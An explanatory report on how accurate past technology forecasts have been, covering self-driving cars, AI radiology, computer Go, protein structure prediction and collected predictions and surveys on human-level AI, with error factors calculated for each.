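As of October, Tesla owners could get only a version of its self-driving software that needs a human driver at the wheel, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). In July 2025, Musk had promised unsupervised personal use in some areas by the end of that year. Tesla now aims to allow it in the second quarter of 2027, but only for cars that join its taxi network and only in the areas the network serves. Musk has since said that trials with private cars "may" start in December 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Hints Model Y Owners Could Join Tesla Robotaxi Trials* (2026)).

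Several large companies abandoned self-driving projects. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked down. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Judging the industry's forecasts by Waymo alone therefore makes them seem more accurate than they were.

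### Error factors under two definitions

Under this table's narrow definition, a forecast came true when the forecaster's own company gave the public rides in part of one city with no employee in the car. Waymo did this in October 2020, and Tesla did it in January 2026 if rides with other cars following behind count. The broad definition requires a car that can drive unsupervised nearly anywhere a person can. No company has done this, so the last column counts the time up to December 2026.

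| Forecast | What was promised | Time given | Narrow factor | Broad factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | People can "experience" the technology | 5 years | 1.6 | at least 2.8 |
| Brin, same day | Commercially available vehicles | 10 years | 0.8 | at least 1.4 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | A teenager needs no licence | 4.5 years | 1.2 | at least 2.6 |
| Musk, December 2015 | Teslas that drive themselves on any road | 2 years | 5.0 | at least 5.5 |
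| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 1.7 years | 4.0 | at least 4.5 |

Brin's ten-year forecast was too long under the narrow definition and too short under the broad one. The narrow definition fits his forecast reasonably well because he named no territory, but it is too lenient for Urmson's, since a taxi service in Phoenix would hardly have let his son go without a driving licence. The choice of definition makes little difference for Musk. His 2015 forecast was about Teslas on any road, but even if Waymo's 2020 service counted towards it, the factor would be 2.4.

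Musk also promised in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In January 2026, a group of enthusiasts completed the trip without taking over from the software, though a person sat ready to do so. The wait was nearly 8 times as long as Musk had predicted.

### Why reliability takes so long

On the kinds of streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, according to the company's safety page (Waymo). That is one every 4.8 million miles, a distance that would take someone who drives 13,000 miles a year more than 350 years to cover. A few thousand smooth miles therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver.

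If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that a car's crash rate is below *r*, testers need this chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/*r* miles without a crash.

| Type of crash | Human rate | Crash-free miles needed to show the car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | about 800,000 |
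| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | about 14 million |
| Death | about 1.1 per 100 million miles | about 275 million |

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the national fatality rate to calculate the figure for deaths. One fatal crash during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

In 2012 Brin said that Google's cars had driven only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, which he called "not good enough". By the same formula, this record could show only that the cars needed such help less than once every 17,000 miles, and the table shows how far short that fell. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) described its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

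By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, but they had about 3. Waymo did this analysis itself, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. A July article in Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review but covers only city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance. The evidence on serious injuries is strong for those streets. But Waymo has only just driven far enough for even a record of no deaths to be conclusive, and its cars have been in fatal crashes that other drivers caused.

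Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 0.4 serious crashes over that distance, so a record with no serious crashes would prove very little about the robotaxis' safety.

Making a car safer also gets harder as it improves, because engineers fix the common problems first. Suppose a car has ten common problems that each cause a failure once every 10,000 miles, and a thousand rare ones that each cause a failure once every 10 million miles. Overall, it fails about once every 900 miles. Fixing the ten common problems brings this to once every 10,000 miles, which looks like rapid progress. The next tenfold improvement requires fixing 900 of the rare problems.

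The engineers also have to find those problems. A test fleet would need to drive about 23 million miles to meet 900 of the thousand rare situations at least once, which would take 23 years at a million miles a year. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so it could now cover that distance in about nine weeks, but only because its cars were already safe enough to run in large numbers. This may partly explain why Waymo spent so long in a few places and then expanded quickly.

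Musk understood much of this, but he still underestimated the gap between a demonstration and a product. In the interview where he promised full autonomy in two years, he said that "demoware is easy; production software is hard". He also dismissed a self-driving car that the hacker George Hotz had built in his garage, because 2,000 lines of code could not cover the "8 billion corner cases of earth". But he thought Tesla already had "all the pieces" and that thousands of people could refine them in two years.

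### Hinton's radiology forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He did not say what would count as "better", so the forecast could mean finding one disease in a set of images, reading every kind of scan, or replacing radiologists.

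Hinton's forecast was too cautious for one task, detecting pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their program CheXNet did this more accurately than the average of four radiologists on 420 images. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The result came about a year after the forecast, which gives an error factor of 0.2.

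In 2018 a group at Mount Sinai in New York trained a similar network to detect pneumonia. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the one with pneumonia the higher score about 93% of the time at the hospitals that had supplied its training images, but only 82% of the time at a hospital that had supplied none.

Reading every kind of scan is harder still. On a test of fifty difficult cases published in September 2025, radiologists scored 83% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's best general-purpose model, scored 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% two months later. The gap may be much smaller now, but a test of fifty cases cannot show how often a system would miss something rare and dangerous in daily practice.

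Many narrower products are on the market. By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 950 AI-enabled devices for radiology. Most handle one or a few tasks, and a radiologist remains responsible for the report.

Some of the best evidence of what such software can do in practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In one group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and higher-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. In the final results, from January 2026, 1.55 women per thousand in the software group developed a cancer between screenings, against 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the software had not made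 screening worse. The trial did not test replacing radiologists, since at least one read every scan.

Employment of radiologists rose instead. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, roughly 50% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke.

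Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and took up 36% of radiologists' time in a Vancouver study published in 2013. Even if software did all of it, the same staff could handle only about 1.6 times as many patients, so growth in demand could keep every radiologist employed. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast for reading scans in general is late by a factor of at least 2, and his ten-year fallback has also passed.

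### Were they right about the technology?

Hinton's reply is a version of a common defence of failed forecasts, that the technology arrived roughly on time but regulation, liability or weak demand slowed its adoption.

For self-driving cars, blaming regulators is a weak defence. Musk's two-year forecast covered only the technology. He expected regulators to need another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. Texas has allowed cars without a human driver since 2017, but Tesla kept an employee in its Austin robotaxis until January 2026. In October 2026 the service was still restricted because of safety problems, which Tesla's head of AI said he hoped to fix in 2027.

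Tesla has a better case for blaming regulation with the Cybercab, its new car without a steering wheel or pedals, since federal rules normally require a brake pedal and regulators are investigating how Tesla certified the car. But this dispute began in 2026, so it cannot explain a deadline missed in 2017. Liability has not stopped Waymo from expanding, although its cars have no driver to share the blame. Demand does not explain the delay either, since Waymo's rides in California rose 50% in the year to September 2026. It may limit growth from here, however, because Waymo's cars now drive almost half their miles in the state with no passenger.

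The defence is stronger for radiology. A hospital that removes the radiologist takes on more of the responsibility for missed tumours. Demand for scans has also grown. Both help explain why accurate software did not reduce radiologists' employment, but they don't show that software could already do all of the reading. European rules have allowed some chest X-ray reports without a radiologist since 2022, when a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, won approval for a program called ChestLink. It issues a report on its own only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report the rest.

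## Go and protein structure: goals reached earlier than predicted

Computers succeeded at Go and protein structure prediction much earlier than many experts had expected. Both have clearer tests than self-driving, where a judge has to decide where the car must be able to drive. The test in Go is a match against a champion, which a computer won in 2016. The test in protein structure prediction is a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A computer program did so well in the 2020 contest that John Moult, who runs it, said "in some sense the problem is solved".

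### Forecasts about Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. I. J. Good made some of the boldest forecasts for human-level AI in the 1960s, but he was much more cautious about Go. In a 1965 New Scientist article, he wrote that a reasonable Go program would be even harder to write than a reasonable chess program, because good play depends more on judgement. The first Go program appeared in 1968 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), and by 1987 programs were playing better than human beginners.

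Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, July 1997) explained why Deep Blue's approach would fail at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player about 200. Even with shortcuts, a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look seven moves ahead for each player. The positions it reached would also be hard to score. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the pieces, but in Go a single stone can turn a large territory over to the other side. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told the newspaper that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go -- maybe even longer".

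The programs of the time gave little reason to doubt him. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from August 1998 in which the program Many Faces of Go lost to a strong amateur despite starting with a handicap of 29 extra stones on the board.

Others were more optimistic. A foundation in Taipei promised $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion, but the offer expired in 2000 with the prize unclaimed. A bet is better evidence of what someone expected than a prize, since a sponsor can offer money for something he thinks unlikely. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook bet the computer scientist John Tromp $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp, a good amateur player, by the end of 2010. Tromp won the match 4–0 in December 2010, then lost a rematch to a different program in January 2012. Programs reached this goal, which was much easier than beating a champion, slightly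 later than Cook predicted, giving him an error factor of about 1.1.

By 2014 the best programs needed a handicap of only about four extra stones against a top professional. For *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a Wired article, Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of these programs, Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought it might take longer. He found that programmers were almost unanimous that computers would win eventually, but many Go players were not sure they ever would.

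AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* gives the dates of both matches. The table includes three more forecasts:

- Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave roughly the same estimate as Coulom, but seven years earlier.
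- The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in programs' playing strength.
- The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that programs might beat the world champion "in about a decade" if they kept improving at the same rate.

| Forecast | Time given | Error factor to Fan Hui match | Error factor to Lee Sedol match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, July 1997 | 100 years or more | at most 0.18 | at most 0.19 |
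| Hsu, 2007 | about 10 years | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | 4 years | about 1.1 | about 1.2 |
| Coulom, May 2014 | about 10 years | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Bostrom, July 2014 | about 10 years | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The Fan Hui match arguably fulfilled Coulom's forecast, since Fan was a professional and AlphaGo had no handicap. The other forecasts were about beating the best players. By a stricter standard, the goal might not count as reached until May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, but this would only raise Coulom's factor to 0.3.

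AI therefore reached the goal in Go much earlier than predicted in three of these forecasts, a little earlier than in Hsu's and slightly later than in Yamashita's. The most accurate forecasts were not the most recent. Coulom and Bostrom had seen about seven more years of progress than Hsu had, but their forecasts were much further off.

It is unclear how many experts shared Coulom's view. When DeepMind announced the win over Fan, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected a program to crack Go within a decade, according to Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016). The policy researcher Miles Brundage disputed how common this view was. On the eve of the Lee match, he wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that he knew of no rigorous survey of experts on computer Go, and that claims of a long wait arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific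 expert polls". In early 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a form of poker, how long Go would take. Bowling correctly predicted five years at most.

The closest thing to a poll was a show of hands in June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary attended by many of the world's leading computer scientists. A moderator asked when computers would beat people at Go, counting down in steps of ten years. Only one man chose less than ten years, and the others laughed, but it took less than four. The poll is weak evidence, because many people never raised a hand and some may have taken "ten years" to mean "within ten years".

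Before the vote, Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, recalled a championship around 1980 where everyone but him had been far too optimistic about when a computer would beat the world chess champion. Thompson had predicted 2011, which was fourteen years too late, an error factor of about 0.55. After hearing this warning against optimism, the audience overestimated how long the next goal would take. Nobody can tell how much the warning affected the vote, but the episode shows how a correction for past optimism can go too far.

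### How AlphaGo chose its moves

The New York Times article's figure of a year and a half per move was a good estimate of how hard it would be to play Go with Deep Blue's method. But Go programmers made most of their later progress with other methods.

The first was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which Coulom introduced in 2006. To judge a position, the program plays many partly random games from it to the end and counts how often each side wins. It keeps the results in a tree of possible moves and plays more of its trial games from the branches that have gone well so far. Programmers no longer needed a formula for scoring a half-finished game, because a finished game is easy to score. Programs using this search reached the level of strong amateurs. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, suggested that randomness might finally let computers master the game. Hsu had thought in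 2007 that the technique would not play a significant role in beating the best humans. His predicted date was nearly right, but he had expected a faster version of Deep Blue's search to beat them.

AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks:

- The *policy network* estimates which moves a strong player would consider. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games that people had played online, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. It lets the search ignore most of the 200 or so legal moves.
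- The *value network* looks at a position and estimates who will win. It gives the program a judgement without a trial game, so the search does not have to follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a fast trial game.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts removed (Nature, 2016). The full single-machine version had an Elo rating of about 2,890. Without the value network, the rating fell to about 2,420, a gap at which the full version would be expected to win about 94% of games between the two. Without the policy network, it fell to about 2,080, and the full version would be expected to win about 99%.

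The combination was fairly easy to imagine in advance. In May 2014, a reader commenting on a blog post with extracts from *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. He said it would not match the best existing programs, but he wanted to see where it failed.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's apparent leap came from hardware. The smallest version DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors. Extra hardware alone raised the program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Comparing the largest version with Crazy Stone therefore reflects both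 better methods and much more computing power.

DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people had written most earlier programs. Other teams were improving quickly. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months by using neural networks. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it was unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for computing power, data and staff.

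Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In January 2016 he said the result came at least a decade ahead of the trend. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* sets out the argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance. On this view, a small technical advance can produce a large jump in ability, and steady progress in the underlying methods gives little warning of the jump.

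In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts measures such jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once, and counts a jump as substantial if it is worth ten years or more. The group found no jump that large in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Its work supports neither side on Go, which was not among its 21 completed case studies. The group also says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has not investigated whether AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several games, was a discontinuity.

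Extending the trend before AlphaGo gives a rough estimate of how early it was. Programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year, and one rank is worth about one handicap stone. If they needed four stones against top professionals in 2014, the trend would have brought them level in 2018, which would make AlphaGo about two years early. Bostrom started from the same rate of improvement but estimated that programs would need about a decade, which would make AlphaGo eight years early. The two estimates differ on how much programs still had to improve. Handicap games measure this more directly than amateur ranks do, although one or two stones of error are likely.

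Both figures are under ten years, but they measure progress only up to the level of the best humans, and AlphaGo kept improving beyond it. By October 2017 a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, so the full jump was larger than the date of the Lee match suggests.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. People preparing for the consequences of a technology need to know when it will arrive, including whether a rich company will decide to pay for it. For them, adjusting for hardware explains the surprise but does not remove it. The adjustment should be made when using Go to judge how hard problems are, because Coulom may have misjudged only how much effort others would put in. According to Brundage, experts at a meeting on AI in games had agreed about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed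 up progress. An error factor of 0.18 therefore overstates how far people misjudged the game itself.

### The misread survey question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers that 352 machine-learning researchers gave between May 3 and June 28, 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI researchers expected computers to take another decade to win at Go, though writers sometimes cite it as proof of this.

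AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the question. Researchers were asked when a system could defeat the best Go players "training only on as many games as the best Go ...". According to the question, Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. The system would therefore have to learn from roughly 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo.

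The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 8.5 years, or about the end of 2024. Those asked for the chance within a fixed number of years put it at only 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty.

No laboratory appears to have shown publicly that it can do this. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without human games, but it played 4.9 million games against itself, about a hundred times Lee's lifetime total, to overtake the version that beat him. Against the 8.5-year answer, the goal may already be late, with an error factor of about 1.2 by October 2026. But the survey asked when the task would be feasible for a leading laboratory that chose to attempt it, and perhaps none has seriously tried. This goal certainly doesn't belong in a list of those reached early.

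### What it means to predict a protein's structure

Proteins carry out most of the processes in living cells. Each is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen described evidence that the sequence determines the shape. If so, a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence.

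For a long time, it was hard to tell whether anyone was succeeding at predicting protein structure. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers published impressive results for new methods that then failed on other proteins. Developers who already know the right answer can adjust a method to produce it, even without meaning to.

In 1994 Moult and his colleagues started a blind test, CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), to prevent this. Every two years, the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. The teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes.

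The main score is the *global distance test*, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and count the percentage of amino acids that fall within each of four distances of their true positions. The distances are 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

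For example, a prediction with 40% of amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and 100% within 8 scores 75. A prediction can earn credit at 8 ångströms by getting the overall fold right, but only a very precise one can do well at 1. Moult treated a score of about 90 as roughly comparable with laboratory methods.

### From CASP12 to CASP14

The hardest category contains proteins for which no known structure provides a good template. For a decade before 2018, the best team's median score there was around 40 or lower.

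| Contest | Best median score, hardest category | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | about 40 | academic groups |
| CASP13, 2018 | about 59 | AlphaFold |
| CASP14, 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

Academic groups had already found the pattern that AlphaFold used. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species suggests which parts of the chain are close together. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a neural network to turn this evidence into estimated distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 replaced the separate steps with one network that repeatedly updated its representations of the related sequences and the amino acid pairs together, then predicted the atoms' positions directly.

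AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in CASP14. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

The hardware objection is weaker for protein structure than for Go. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on what it said was comparable to 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount for a large laboratory in 2020. The data took more work to produce, since AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. A forecaster who looked only at prediction methods would have missed how much of the work those laboratories had already done.

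### Forecasts about protein structure

Protein researchers left few dated forecasts, so most of the evidence that the goal was reached early is surprise expressed afterwards. In November 2020 Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Janet Thornton, who had worked on protein structure for most of her career, said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Moult recalled having wondered whether the field would ever get there. All three were well informed, but they gave no dates, so we can't calculate an error factor from their statements.

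Earlier claims were more optimistic. In 2005 Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick argued in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that the structures already in the public archive could, in principle, be enough to solve the problem for proteins with a single compact unit. In 2007 Ken Dill and colleagues wrote, in a review subtitled "when will it be solved?", that there had been much progress on a problem that once seemed a grand challenge. A news article in Science the following year was headlined "Problem Solved*", with the footnote "*Sort of". None of these publications set a deadline, but a reader who took the headline literally would have been about twelve years too early. Zhang and Skolnick's claim looks better in hindsight, since AlphaFold 2 learned from a larger version of the same archive.

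The 2018 results gave those who saw them unusually strong reason to revise their predictions. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, asked "What just happened?" in the title of a blog post that December. He estimated that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one.

The best median score rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2018. A reader extending that trend after the 2018 contest would have roughly forecast 78 in 2020 and 97 in 2022, first passing 90 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the hardest category and above 90 overall in 2020. If that counts as success, it took two years from 2018 instead of the projected four, an error factor of about 0.5. The scores from 2006 to 2016 were nearly flat, so extending them alone would have given no date.

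Protein structure prediction therefore succeeded earlier than many specialists remember expecting, and somewhat earlier than the trend after AlphaFold's first success suggested, but not earlier than the most hopeful claims of the 2000s. The evidence is weaker than for Go, where Hut and Coulom at least gave figures before the result.

### What AlphaFold 2 did not solve

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't show how the chain folds into it, a question biologists also call the protein-folding problem. Its predictions are also less complete than the contest scores suggest. When DeepMind applied it to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it placed 58% of the amino acids with confidence. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, so not all of these gaps are failures.

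In a Nature Methods paper published in late 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory measurements. Even among the parts that the program marked as most reliable, about 10% had errors too large for detailed work such as designing drugs. Many proteins also switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one. It was not designed to predict how a single mutation changes a structure, or how a drug molecule binds to a protein.

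DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs extended the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. That October, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who received his half for designing new proteins.

Progress has been uneven. In the CASP16 assessments, published in 2025 and still the latest CASP results in October 2026, the best predictions for single compact units of protein got the overall fold right in every case. Teams still had trouble with large assemblies of several proteins and with how antibodies attach to their targets, and their RNA predictions were often poor when no similar structure was known. A forecast about the shape of a single chain can therefore count as fulfilled, but one about how proteins move and what they bind to is still unresolved, or late if its date has passed.

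## Collected predictions and expert surveys

People remember Simon's chess forecast and Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis because both missed by so much, and they remember AlphaGo because it won earlier than expected. Measuring how often forecasters err, and in which direction, requires counting the less memorable forecasts too.

Researchers have collected predictions of human-level AI in two ways. Some have searched the literature for every dated prediction they could find, and others have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. One survey also asked about 32 smaller goals, and enough time has passed to score many of the answers.

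### A collection of 95 predictions

The best-known collection comes from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a human's. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these dates in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

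The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong turned each one into a single year:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint.
- If someone named the year when the chance would reach 50%, he took that year.
- If the prediction summarised the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone gave a date only for a machine below or far above human level, he used that date unchanged.

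Some phrases required a judgement call. For example, someone who wrote "within thirty years" in 2000 may have meant a range, with a midpoint of 2015, or a deadline of 2030.

The experts' predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala thought there were good reasons to expect this. Research on expertise has found that people judge well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and nobody predicting human-level AI had received any.

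Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. One is the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law.

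The other theory is that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The data fitted this theory better. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 classed as non-expert. But nearly two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range.

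It can be reasonable to keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Suppose someone believes that it has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if nobody has built it yet. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.97ⁿ, which first falls below a half when *n* is 23. This person's median estimate would therefore be 23 years away in both 1960 and 2010. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable sets of probabilities look the same after time has passed. However, someone who learned from decades of failure would probably lower the 3%, which would move the expected date further away.

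### The misread column

The paper's most striking claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this claim to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with her. Their public data had a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, but none for who was an expert. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. This label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper.

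An expert who gave an argument for a date counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported the disputed Minsky quotation in Life, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's actual field. In this table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

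| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the cluster comes mostly from AGI researchers and futurists. People who work on AGI probably chose the field partly because they already thought AGI was near, so their optimism may reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there.

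### What changed on re-analysis

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* revises the collection, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person made less than ten years apart. It also added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

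AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently. Armstrong had estimated each person's median date, whereas AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which the person had said that human-level AI was more likely than not. This method gives the same date for "in about a hundred years" and "within about a hundred years", which Armstrong's method could put fifty years apart. The recorded dates tend to be later than the ones people had in mind, because someone who expects AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060, and answers yes, is recorded as predicting 2060. The median under this method is 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's.

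The re-analysis supports the view that the early public forecasters were unusually optimistic. The median prediction in the collection was 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be (½)⁶, or 1.6%. By contrast, predictions from before and after 2000 looked similar.

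Armstrong and Sotala had also drawn a warning from 15 predictions that had already failed. These were spread over short and long waits in much the same way as the whole set, so the authors thought that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts found a flaw in this argument, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, with no AI, six of the nine predictions have failed:

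- all three of the ten-year predictions
- two of the twenty-year predictions
- one of the thirty-year predictions.

Ten-year predictions make up a third of the total but half of the failures. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set, even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the timelines are similar, as they were here, the newer predictions probably differ from the older ones, so the similarity is not evidence that they share the old errors.

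### Who got into the collection

AI Impacts could correct the coding, but not the way in which people had found the predictions. Muehlhauser examined the 65 that remained and found that 46 of them came from three groups:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists.
- 18 came from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists since the 1990s.
- 23 came from interviews that a writer named Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

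The futurists read and wrote to one another, so their 18 forecasts are not independent. The search may also have been biased, because MIRI commissioned it, created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and was co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists. Muehlhauser thought people from another network, such as the machine-learning community, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in these 18.

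*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace 2015) points out that the overall median depends on whose predictions are included, because different groups predict quite different dates. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Adding more people from one group could therefore move the overall median by years, even if nobody's views changed.

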